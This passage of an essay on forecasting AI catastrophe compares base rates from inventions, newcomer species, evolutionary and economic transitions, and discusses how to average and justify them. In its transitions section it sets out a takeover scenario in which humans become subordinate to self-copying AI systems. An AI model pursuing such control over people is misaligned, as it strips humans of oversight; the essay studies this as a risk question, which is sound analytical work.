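However, AI may exceed humans by far more than humans exceeded other animals. Carlsmith notes that computer processors run about ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AI systems are much easier to copy and edit than brains. The people who spread across the world during the Ice Age had stone tools and, on one estimate Cardini cites, may never have numbered more than half of London's current population. Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether his species figures are too high or too low for AI, but if anything he leans towards too low, because an AI's absolute intelligence should matter as well as its advantage over humans, especially if it can improve itself.

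The effect of a larger gap depends on the starting figure. A forecaster who starts with the 50% loss after humans arrived can at most double her estimate, however large AI's advantage is, while good design could reduce it to almost nothing. If she starts with 0.11% for the average primate, good design can remove very little risk, but an advantage like the one humans had would raise the estimate 450-fold.

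## Counting by major evolutionary and economic transitions

Most new species have little effect on the world, but humans were an exception. Someone who expects AI to be another exception has reason to count only the rare occasions when life or human society took on a new form, rather than every new species. In the history of life, biologists call these occasions major evolutionary transitions. Economists have a shorter list, which includes the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

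### What belongs on the list

In the 1990s the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life became more complex through a small number of transitions, each of which changed how living things store and pass on information. In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced on their own also became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger, as the cells in an animal's body do.

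*The origins of life* (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1999) lists eight transitions. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) cuts the list to seven. It treats chromosomes as a stage in the origin of the first cells, and sex as a stage in the origin of eukaryotic cells, the complex cells that make up animals and plants. It also adds plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae and began as bacteria living inside other cells. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a third list, by Herron. Herron's list includes only transitions that created a new kind of evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole.

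| Origin of | Original list | Szathmáry's revision | Herron's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and the first cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chromosomes | Yes | Part of first cells | Yes |
| Genetic code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eukaryotic cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Part of eukaryotic cells | No |
| Plastids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellular organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal societies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
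| Human societies with language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutualisms | No | No | Yes |
| Colonial animals | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Herron's list has the same number of transitions as the original, but the two lists share only five. Four transitions appear as separate entries on all three lists, which together contain 11 different entries. Herron's list omits human language, the transition most like the arrival of AI, because people in a society still reproduce as individuals.

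Each entry is also a kind of event that may have happened many times. Multicellular life evolved repeatedly, and Szathmáry describes "limited transitions", such as lichens and the supercolonies of some ants, which have the usual features of a major transition but never gave rise to a vast range of new species. If a forecaster counted every occurrence and found 40, none of them catastrophic, the Jeffreys estimate of the probability that the next one would be catastrophic would be 1.2%. If the forecaster counted only the eight kinds of transition on the original list, the estimate would be 5.6%.

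### Foraging, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, were a good fit for estimates of world output over two million years. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and each period multiplied it by a few hundred. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new period might begin within a century, with an economy that doubled in days. He has since argued that machines able to do most human work are a likely cause of such a shift.

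Three modes have two transitions between them, which gives the earlier estimate of 16.7% if neither was a catastrophe. Counting the appearance of foraging humans as another transition raises n to 3 and lowers the estimate to 12.5%.

Hanson's curve also suggests that farming substituted for foraging, whereas industry complemented farming, which made the industrial transition smoother. People doing the older kind of work can gain from a transition if the new kind complements it. Whether AI would replace human work or make it more valuable therefore matters more than its place in the sequence of transitions, and we can't infer which it would do from two past transitions that differed in this respect.

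### AI as the next transition

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argue that a major transition combining technology, biology and society is already under way. They compare digital information to DNA because computers copy the information with very few errors, people and algorithms select which items spread, and AI systems act on it much as a body acts on its genes. In 2014 the world's digital storage held about 500 times as much information as one copy of every living person's genome. At the growth rate of the time, it would match the DNA in all the cells on Earth in about 110 years.

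These comparisons support the claim that information storage is changing, which is the original test for a transition. They are weak evidence about control, because a million copies of a video take up a lot of storage without controlling anything. Gillings and colleagues leave the fate of humans open. Digital and biological information might compete through natural selection, or they might merge into a "superorganism" that divides the work with little conflict. In Macquarie University's *Man vs Wi-Fi*, Gillings adds that any symbiosis in nature can turn parasitic.

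Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, sets a stricter test. For humans and AI to become one evolutionary individual, human-AI pairs must differ from one another, leave offspring pairs and pass on the traits that affect their success. Rainey thinks a simple law could meet these conditions by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Natural selection would then act on each person and device together, and he expects people to become increasingly dependent on the device.

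He supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The experimenters put an even mixture of the two into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the color of an even mix, both strains survived.

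An outside rule can therefore hold a partnership together even when one partner would otherwise crowd out the other. The experiment does not show that the partners come to need each other, and Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step. The experiment also took 35 generations, which would be nearly nine centuries for humans. Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable", which is plausible for its beginning but not for its completion.

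In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes a route that might be faster. Businesses compete, but they don't normally produce offspring. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system and recruit new people to work with it. Competition would favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and those businesses would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's decisions.

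Rainey compares the human role to that of the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to eukaryotic cells. It descends from a free-living bacterium that joined with another microbe, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Humans could likewise become essential but subordinate, and having created AI would not protect them. His collaborator Michael Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. Those gains did not necessarily benefit the parts that lost their autonomy.

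Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, expects less contact between humans and AI. He suggests that if both behave intelligently, harm to biology might be minimal, because the environments that suit them best are vastly different. None of these arguments implies that human extinction is the expected result of a transition. Rainey's argument is about dependence and control, so it is more relevant to takeover than to extinction.

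### Two judgments and one formula

To turn a list of transitions into a probability, a forecaster has to decide how many there were and how many were catastrophes for the incumbents. The Jeffreys estimates are:

| Transitions counted | n | No catastrophes | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic transitions | 2 | 16.7% | 50% | – |
| Entries on all three evolutionary lists | 4 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
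| Szathmáry's revision | 7 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 43.8% |
| Original list | 8 | 5.6% | 16.7% | 39% |
| Every entry on any list | 11 | 4.2% | 12.5% | 29% |

Disagreement about which transitions were catastrophes affects this estimate more than disagreement about which transitions to include. Counting four evolutionary transitions instead of 11 raises the estimate by a factor of 2.4, while counting three catastrophes instead of none raises it by a factor of seven.

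The table gives an estimate of 16.7% both for no catastrophes in two transitions and for one in eight, but the first estimate is less certain. After two transitions without a catastrophe, a forecaster using the Jeffreys prior should give a 17% chance that the true risk is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above half. After one catastrophe in eight transitions, both chances are below 2%.

With only two trials, the estimate also comes almost entirely from the prior's even odds. A forecaster who started at one in 1,000, as in the earlier example with inventions, would end at one in 1,004 after counting the two economic transitions.

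### What happened to the incumbents

Four well-known upheavals show how hard it is to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

Cyanobacteria may have caused the first large change in which organisms dominated the Earth's surface. These microbes use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste, and oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. The microbes that had dominated until then lived without oxygen, and it was poisonous to many of them. Some species probably died out, but the microbial fossil record is too poor to show how many. The group survived and still lives in places that oxygen doesn't reach, such as deep mud and animal guts, but it lost an enormous amount of territory as a side effect of the cyanobacteria's waste.

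Mills and colleagues describe another effect, which Schulze-Makuch and Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Oxygen destroyed the chemical conditions that had allowed life to begin, but life continued. A newcomer can thus remove the conditions in which the incumbents arose without wiping out the incumbents.

The Ediacaran fauna is a better candidate for extinction. These soft-bodied organisms lived on the sea floor, many of them among mats of microbes, until most disappeared from the fossil record around 539 million years ago. At about the same time, burrowing animals broke up the mats. This may have destroyed the organisms' habitat, but predators or changes in the oxygen supply could also have caused the disappearance. Burrowing could also have made soft bodies less likely to fossilise, in which case some of the organisms lived on after their fossils stopped.

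None of the three lists has a separate entry for either case. Cyanobacteria didn't combine into a new kind of individual, and Mills and colleagues note that their form of photosynthesis is not a major transition. The Ediacaran victims were themselves multicellular, which makes it hard to blame their loss on the origin of multicellular organisms, a transition that is on the lists. Adding both cases to the numerator but leaving n at eight would give two catastrophes in eight trials, an estimate of 28%. That count would be inconsistent, because it would include dramatic changes from outside the list only when they ended badly. A count that includes these two cases should also include other large ecological changes, such as the spread of plants onto land.

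How the incumbents fared when free-living cells became parts of larger ones depends on which cells count as the incumbents. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost its independence, but its descendants now live in nearly every animal and plant cell. *Operationalizing major evolutionary transitions* (2019) describes similar losses in worker ants, members of colonial sea animals and the cells of animal bodies, which can do much less than their free-living ancestors could. Most bacteria, however, never joined a larger cell, and they did very well. Szathmáry notes that one can still regard the Earth as a habitat dominated by prokaryotes, the simple cells that preceded eukaryotes.

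If the incumbents are the cells that joined, they lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind, according to *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Counting all eight entries on Herron's list this way gives a Jeffreys estimate of 94% that the parts will lose autonomy in the next transition too. But the estimate is high mostly because of the definition, since a change in which the parts kept their independence wouldn't qualify for the list. The estimate could apply to humans only if they and AI came to reproduce as a unit, which is the point in dispute. If the incumbents are instead the cells that stayed outside, they mostly survived.

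The shift to farming also had mixed results for foragers. Some became farmers. Others lost their land to incoming farmers, died of violence or disease, or married into farming communities. Ancient DNA shows that many Europeans descend from both foragers and farmers. A few peoples, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, still live largely by foraging. No human species died out, but foragers went from using nearly all the inhabited land to using very little of it.

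The fact that no economic transition caused human extinction is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Humans were both the newcomers and the incumbents, so the species was never at risk from a rival. If the first farmers had killed every forager on Earth, a count of human extinctions would still be zero. A forecaster who wants to learn about a nonhuman newcomer has to treat foragers as the incumbent, and the transition to farming then looks like a takeover with heavy local losses.

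The four upheavals include one possible catastrophe if we count extinctions (the Ediacaran one, whose cause is uncertain) and at least three if we count losses of control. But a forecaster shouldn't use these four cases as a separate sample in the formula, because they are famous for how badly some of the incumbents fared.

### A good match with few cases

Despite these problems, transitions resemble what people fear from AI more closely than most centuries or inventions do. Several were rare, large changes in who or what controlled resources. In some, one group was absorbed by another or became dependent on it, which a count of extinctions would leave out. The objection that AI would be unprecedented is also weaker here, because the first eukaryotic cell and the first farm were unprecedented too.

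The drawback of this close match is that a forecaster can recognise a major transition only from its consequences. Nobody watching the first eukaryotic cell could have known that its descendants would include trees and whales. Szathmáry suggests that some limited transitions may still turn into major ones over billions of years. Observers can't yet tell whether AI is a limited or a major transition, so counting it as major assumes much of what the forecast is meant to estimate. Someone who gives AI an even chance of becoming a major transition should halve the estimate, for example from 5.6% to 2.8%, and then add the risk from AI that falls short of one.

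Even for past transitions, the boundaries are unclear. Gillings and colleagues date culture to about 100,000 years ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that human bands and their culture merged into a higher-level unit more than 500,000 years ago, and possibly two million years ago. Rainey finds it hard, though not impossible, to argue that humans are the product of a transition in individuality at all. Mills and colleagues warn that the list of transitions was never meant to be a collection of important innovations, and they call it a category error to treat it as the unlikely steps that led to humans. Using it as a list of threats to incumbents risks the same error.

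The spans between transitions are also very unequal. Gillings and colleagues estimate that about a billion years passed between the first DNA genomes and eukaryotic cells, and roughly two billion more before animals with nervous systems. Language came 500 million years after that, writing 100,000 years after language, and printing 4,500 years after writing. Some of this apparent acceleration is surely real, but historians also know the recent past in much finer detail, and a change as small as printing would be invisible if it had happened two billion years ago. Forecasters also can't easily estimate a fifty-year risk from cases in which the losses may have built up over millions of years.

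Finally, the list comes from lineages that survived. Mills and colleagues cite the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who studied groups that had fairly recently evolved a feature also found elsewhere. Between half and three-quarters of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small could easily vanish. A modern example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba with three known photosynthetic species, which independently acquired photosynthetic bacteria some 90 to 140 million years ago. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today could identify them as a separate origin of photosynthesis in complex cells.

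The missing cases could push the estimate either way. Counting newcomers that failed without doing harm would raise n and lower the estimated risk per attempt. Established species may often have kept such newcomers from spreading by already occupying the available space, which Mills and colleagues suggest is one reason some innovations appear only once. But incumbents that died out completely may also have left no trace, and counting them would raise the numerator. For example, the replicators that existed before the first cells have no known free-living descendants, and biologists can't tell how many lineages died out and how many survive as genes inside cells.

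## The counts compared as probabilities per century

The table below compares the counts by time, technology, species and transition. The last column gives the assumption that affects each figure most.

| Unit | Past trials | Events | Future trials | Probability | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.017% | Next century | The next century is like past ones |
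| Years since 1945 | 81 | 0 | 100 | 33% | Next century | Even odds of extinction in the first year |
| Threatening inventions | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0.61% | First 50 years of AI | Which inventions looked threatening |
| Categories of threatening technology | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5.0% | First 50 years of AI | How broad a category is |
| Newcomers: all primates | 450 | 1 | 1 | 0.11% | AI, no time limit | Every primate was a fair test |
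| Newcomers: great apes | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6.25% | AI, no time limit | Every great ape was a fair test |
| Newcomers: humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | AI, no time limit | AI would affect us as we affected large animals |
| Evolutionary transitions | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5.6% | AI, no time limit | None of the eight was a catastrophe |
| Economic transitions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 16.7% | AI, no time limit | Even odds on the first transition |

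In the three species rows, the one event is the mass extinction that followed the spread of humans. The probability in each of these rows is 50%, the share of large mammal species that died out, divided by the number of newcomers. The other rows use the Jeffreys formula.

### From events to centuries

Only the first two figures are per century. The other seven are per event, so a forecaster has to multiply them by the chance that AI arrives during the century and by the share of its risk that falls before the century ends.

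If superhuman AI is certain to arrive once, in the first half of the century, the two technology figures need no change, because each covers the fifty years after an invention. If the chance of arrival is only even, they halve to 0.3% and 2.5%. If AI is certain to arrive but is equally likely to do so in any year of the century, and the danger stays constant for fifty years, about three-quarters of the danger falls within the century, which reduces the 0.61% to 0.46%.

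Timing matters much more for the species figures. Large mammals died out over about 47,000 years, or 470 centuries. At a steady rate, losing half the species over that period means losing about 0.15% per century. If AI acted no faster than humans did, the 50% figure would fall to 0.15% for its first century. The figure would stay at 50% only if AI did in one century what took humans 470. The transition figures require a similar assumption, but the evolutionary transitions happened so slowly that we could learn little about AI from a steady rate.

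### Extinction from any cause and extinction by AI

The first two rows cover extinction from any cause, while the others cover extinction by AI, so some of the estimates can be true together. For example, a forecaster can consistently put the chance of extinction at 33% from all causes and 0.61% from AI, since the rest of the risk could come from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

A forecaster can't put the risk from all causes at 0.017% and the risk from AI at 0.61% over the same century, because AI is one of the causes. Even the 0.11% for an average primate is too high if AI arrives and does its damage within the century. Anyone who accepts one of the per-event figures and expects that timing has to reject the assumption that the next century will be like the past 3,000.

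The count of inventions also gave an 11% chance that at least one of the next century's threatening inventions causes extinction. That figure covers all new technologies, which makes it more comparable to the estimates in the first two rows, and it falls between those estimates of 0.017% and 33%.

### Changing one choice at a time

To see where the spread comes from, we can start with the estimate of 0.61%. It uses inventions as the unit, extinction as the event, the Jeffreys prior and one trial for AI. Changing one choice and keeping the others fixed gives:

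| Choice changed | Alternatives | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Centuries to economic transitions | 0.017% | 16.7% | 1,000 |
| Prior | Haldane's rule to Laplace's rule | 0.015% | 1.2% | 83 |
| Trials that AI adds | 1 to 100 | 0.61% | 33% | 54 |

The counting unit contributes most to the differences between these probabilities. The prior could matter more only for a forecaster with a strong initial opinion, such as someone who gave the first threatening invention a one in a million chance of ending humanity.

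The main table also shows the effect of the number of trials. Inventions and years since 1945 both have 81 past trials without an extinction, so their probabilities differ (0.61% and 33%) only because the next century adds one invention but 100 years. Freitas-Groff found a similar effect when he counted each AI company, patent or publication as a separate system, which raised his estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 10 to 100. He treated the systems' risks as independent, which he calls an unrealistic simplification.

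The count of inventions doesn't cover smaller disasters, so the effect of choosing a different event is easier to measure with another record. Jacob Steinhardt's yearly rates for mass deaths imply about an 87% chance per century of an event that kills at least 1% of humanity, and about an 18% chance of one that kills at least 10%. Counting by century gives 0.017% for extinction. Changing the event can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 5,000, as much as changing the unit or more. But forecasters who choose different events are answering different questions. When they all forecast extinction, the unit is the largest source of disagreement in these examples.

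Freitas-Groff's average for product defects mixes different events. He includes defects as a reference class because a disastrous AI might resemble a faulty product. He estimates that 25% of cars on the road are under a recall notice and 3.7% are under one that involves a risk of death. His rough estimate of the chance that a defective component kills a given car's owner is one in 27 million. All three estimates are per car, but the highest is nearly seven million times the lowest. All three go into his average for products, which goes into his overall estimate for AI.

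### Averaging the estimates

Freitas-Groff combined his reference classes with two kinds of weighted average, over three periods:

| Period after superhuman AI arrives | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic divided by geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 1.04% | 0.0071% | 146 |
| First fifty years | 3.75% | 0.032% | 116 |
| No time limit | 4.98% | 0.13% | 38 |

He also gives an overall range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, which reflects different ways of combining and interpreting the classes. The individual estimates for extinction vary more, from zero to 67%.

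He describes the work as rough, and his tables contain slips. The row for AI killing eight billion people within fifty years gives a geometric mean of 0.139% and a maximum of 0.104%, but a mean cannot exceed the maximum, so the row is unreliable. The maximum is probably the mistake, because it is the same as the ten-year maximum, while the fifty-year means are five times the ten-year ones. The species class, to which he gives the most weight, has a fifty-year arithmetic mean of 6.7% in his summary but 8.2% in the detailed section.

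A larger error seems to affect his estimates for takeover. His geometric mean for the share of resources that AI will control is 0.8% after ten years, 26% after fifty years and 3.3% eventually. None of the four classes he averaged has a higher geometric mean after fifty years than eventually. Unless he changed the weights, the 26%, which is the top of his headline range of 16% to 26%, must be wrong.

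### Why the two averages differ

An arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. Freitas-Groff uses the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For two estimates, we multiply their odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose one reference class gives 8% and another gives 0.0002%. Their arithmetic mean is 4%. The corresponding odds are about 0.087 and 0.000002, and their geometric mean is about 0.00042, which is a probability of about 0.042%. The two means differ by a factor of almost 100 because the two estimates differ by a factor of 40,000. When both probabilities are small and far apart, the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean is roughly half the square root of the ratio between the estimates.

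The arithmetic mean hardly depends on the smaller estimate. If 0.0002% were a thousand times smaller, it would still be 4%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.0013%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value. Extremely small estimates cause almost the same problem. For example, he lists 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ as the yearly chance that the vacuum of space collapses and destroys everything, and the geometric mean of that figure and 8% is below 10⁻³³⁰.

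The choice of mean matters much less when the probabilities are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of three weather models that put the chance of a direct hit by a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 35%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 31%.

Estimates of AI risk are often small enough for the choice of average to matter. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean for the same model is 9.7%. Bates argues that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

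### Which average suits base rates?

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that geometric averaging of forecasts typically does better than arithmetic averaging on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities from experts. Much of that evidence comes from people's overall judgments about questions that were later settled, whereas a base rate by design leaves out most of what the forecaster knows.

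*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) identifies conditions under which the geometric mean is exactly right, such as when two reports repeat the same evidence, but a count of inventions and a count of extinct mammals don't repeat the same evidence.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when one of several models is roughly correct but we don't know which. That description fits the counting units better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two models a 50% chance of being right: technology categories, which gives 5%, and primate newcomers, which gives 0.11%. By the ordinary rules of probability, her overall estimate should be the arithmetic mean, about 2.6%. The geometric mean, about 0.76%, would be too low.

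The post also shows that geometric averaging of odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. Rescaling the results fixes the total, but the probability of one event then depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

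Arithmetic averaging also has a weakness, which is that one high estimate can dominate the result. A reader of the post gives the example of a lottery ticket. Nine people put its chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying. A forecaster who knows how lotteries work should give the tenth person's estimate almost no weight. An average of base rates can be distorted in the same way by one badly chosen count with a high figure.

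### How the weights bring back the choice of unit

The three species figures, 0.11%, 6.25% and 50%, have an arithmetic mean of 18.8% when weighted equally. If the 50% figure, which counts only humans, gets a tenth of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the mean is 7.9%. Under the argument for arithmetic averaging, the weight on the 50% figure should be the probability that humans are the only relevant newcomer, so a forecaster who hoped to avoid a judgment about units by averaging still has to make one.

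Equal weights don't avoid the problem either, because someone has to decide what counts as one estimate. Averaging the 50% for humans with the 5% for technology categories gives 27.5%. Replacing the 5% with all three of Freitas-Groff's estimates from the history of inventions (0.61%, 5.0% and 6.3%) lowers the average to 15.5%, mostly because the history of inventions now supplies three of the four figures instead of one of two.

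Freitas-Groff starts by weighting the estimates equally, then reduces the weight of those that are largely redundant. He also departs from equal weights when he finds one class much more plausible than another. His preference for species and known threats is reasonable, but it largely determines the result. If species had half the total weight, they would supply about 3.3 of the 3.75 percentage points in his fifty-year average. Moving that half to known threats would lower the average to about 0.4%.

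## Whether any counting unit can be defended

Weights like these are only as good as the reasons for preferring one counting unit to another. Some critics think there are no such reasons, and that forecasters should stop using base rates for AI catastrophe. In outline, they argue:

1. A base rate needs a counting unit.
2. Several units fit the historical record and give very different probabilities.
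3. Nothing in the record favours one of these units over the others.
4. So nobody can justify a base rate for AI catastrophe.

It is hard to dispute that a base rate needs a unit. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives the same answer however finely we divide time, but it still measures exposure in time instead of inventions. Several units fit the record, but only because humans have survived every century, invention and transition, so the absence of human extinctions is consistent with counting any of them.

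The claim that nothing in the record favours one unit is easier to attack. It is true if "the record" means the list of human extinctions, because that list is empty. But historians also know, for example, that no century before the twentieth contained a nuclear weapon, which is a reason not to use those centuries to estimate the danger of nuclear war. Knowledge of this kind can give a reason to prefer one unit over another even though no extinction has occurred.

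### Two objections to reference classes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a base rate is only as good as the similarity between the processes behind the past cases and the new one. Coin tosses are at one end of their scale because every toss works the same way, followed by car accidents and then political events. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI extinction much further along the scale than a Greek exit.

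They concede, however, that the difference is one of degree and that no forecast has a single correct reference class. This concession weakens their conclusion. If similarity of process can rank coin tosses above car accidents, it can also rank one count for AI above another. Part of their objection still stands, because the cases behind even the best count may be too unlike AI to give a number that a government could justify to the public. They think a government needs such a justification before it places burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models.

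The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its own favourite reference class as if that settled the matter. He says AI is less like the members of any of these classes than those members are like one another. He would rather discuss how a particular AI system would work and what it would do.

These critics all reject base rates, but they disagree about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments about mechanism can't support a probability either, because nobody has a good enough theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Yudkowsky thinks such arguments show that extinction is very likely, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists his estimate as above 95%. Rejecting base rates therefore doesn't imply that the risk is low or that it is high.

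Yudkowsky's method also involves a judgment about reference classes. Someone who says that we should understand AI by working through the details, rather than by looking at similar cases, is classing it with the problems that are best understood that way. AI may well be one of them, but that claim needs evidence too.

### Tests for a counting unit

We can check some features of a good unit without knowing the right answer in advance:

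1. The danger should grow with the number of units. If exposure doubles, the expected number of events should roughly double.
2. The units should be exchangeable, so that nothing known beforehand marks some of them as more dangerous.
3. Two people should be able to count the units without knowing how each one turned out.
4. There should be enough units, including enough in which the event happened.
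5. A rate estimated from some of the cases should predict the rest.

Commercial flying has enough data to illustrate the tests. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. The flight is a better unit here than the kilometre, though not a perfect one, because most fatal accidents happen near the start or end of a flight, and a long flight takes off and lands only once. Suppose a tenth of the danger of a 500-kilometre flight comes from cruising. A 5,000-kilometre flight, with ten times as much cruising, is then 1.9 times as dangerous. Counting by flight treats the two as equally dangerous, while counting by kilometre makes the longer one ten times as dangerous.

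Flights are also easy to count fairly, because airlines log every departure before anyone knows how it will end. But even tens of millions of flights can include too few accidents to give a stable rate, so a forecaster needs to pool many years. The same association counted only one fatal accident in 2023, and a forecaster who relied on that year alone would have expected about one in 2024.

For nuclear power, the usual unit is the reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. Calendar years would be a poor choice because the number of power reactors has grown from about 80 in 1970 to more than 400 today. Power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting damaged reactors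 instead of accidents gives five events, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. But those three meltdowns followed the same tsunami, so they were not independent.

The reactor-year is worse at predicting later cases from earlier ones. About 4,000 reactor-years had passed by the Chernobyl accident, the second of the three. At that rate, there would have been eight accidents in the next 16,000 reactor-years, but there was one. Ending the first period just after an accident exaggerates the contrast. Still, reactors probably became safer as engineers and operators learned from the early accidents, in which case later reactor-years are a better guide to the future.

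Calendar time can be a good unit when the danger is always present. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* uses centuries of data on natural plagues to get a rate of about 25% per century, or 20% for 2022 to 2100. It then notes that medicine is better now than in most of those centuries. A forecaster can adjust for this because earlier centuries had the same kind of hazard.

### Applying the tests to AI

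None of the four units used for AI passes every test:

| Unit | Does the danger grow with the count? | Are the units exchangeable? | Can people count them without hindsight? | Are there enough cases? | Does the count predict held-out cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | For natural hazards, not for AI | No | Yes | Many years, no extinctions | Too few events to tell |
| Technologies | Plausibly | Doubtful | No | 7 to 81, no extinctions | Too few events to tell |
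| Newcomer species | If each has a large advantage | No | Partly | Many extinctions, one main newcomer | For some continents |
| Transitions | Plausibly | No | No | 2 to 11 | Too few events to tell |

Years are the easiest unit to count, but a year without advanced AI involves no exposure to it. Technologies are a better unit in this respect, because if unfamiliar inventions are dangerous, more of them should mean more danger. Their main weakness is that hindsight affects the count, and this is an even greater problem for transitions.

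Predictive accuracy can't show which unit is best when the records contain no events. Suppose a forecaster uses the first half of each record to predict the second half. After 150,000 years without extinction, the Jeffreys formula gives a 29% chance of extinction in the next 150,000. After 40 inventions without extinction, it gives the same chance for the next 40. Humanity survived in both cases, so the two forecasts were equally accurate.

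Comparing the units over the same period helps only a little in choosing between them. If 22 of Freitas-Groff's 81 threatening inventions appeared in the past century, someone counting inventions would have given humanity an 85% chance of surviving it, while someone counting centuries would have given more than 99.9%. Humanity's survival therefore favours counting centuries, but by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2 to 1.

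Species allow a more useful test because their record contains extinctions. We can take Barnosky's figures for the loss of large-mammal genera, leave out one continent and predict its losses from others:

| Continent left out | Continents used | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | North and South America | 79% | 88% |
| South America | Australia and North America | 76% | 83% |
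| North America | Australia and South America | 84% | 72% |
| Africa | The other four | 72% | 21% |

The first three predictions are off by 12 percentage points or less, while the one for Africa is off by 51. The arrival of humans on a continent with no earlier human species is therefore a reasonable unit for predicting what happens to its large mammals. But humans are the newcomer in every case in the table, so the test can't show whether the count also works for AI.

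The most important of the five tests is whether the danger grows with the count, because a rate based on a unit unrelated to the danger doesn't measure that danger, however precise the rate is. This test weighs against using the 3,000 centuries of human existence, and against treating every primate species as a newcomer with a large advantage. The remaining counts still give figures from 0.6% to 50%. There are therefore reasons to favour some units over others, which the critics deny, but they are right that the evidence doesn't single out one number.

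### What philosophers have proposed

Philosophers have debated how to choose among reference classes since the nineteenth century. Hans Reichenbach, who thought probabilities were long-run frequencies, advised in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. A doctor estimating a 60-year-old smoker's risk of a heart attack should prefer figures for smokers in their sixties to figures for all adults, but she shouldn't narrow the class until it contains only three people, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

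For AI, narrowing the class makes its statistics less reliable. The class of superhuman AI systems is very narrow but has no members yet. Current AI systems have a record of smaller incidents but no extinctions. Reichenbach's rule also works best when one class lies inside another, as adult smokers lie inside the class of adults. Neither threatening inventions nor more capable newcomers lie inside the other class. AI may belong to both, but no past case clearly does, so there are no statistics for the overlap.

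In *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no relevant factor divides it into parts with different rates. This choice keeps as much data as possible without mixing unlike cases.

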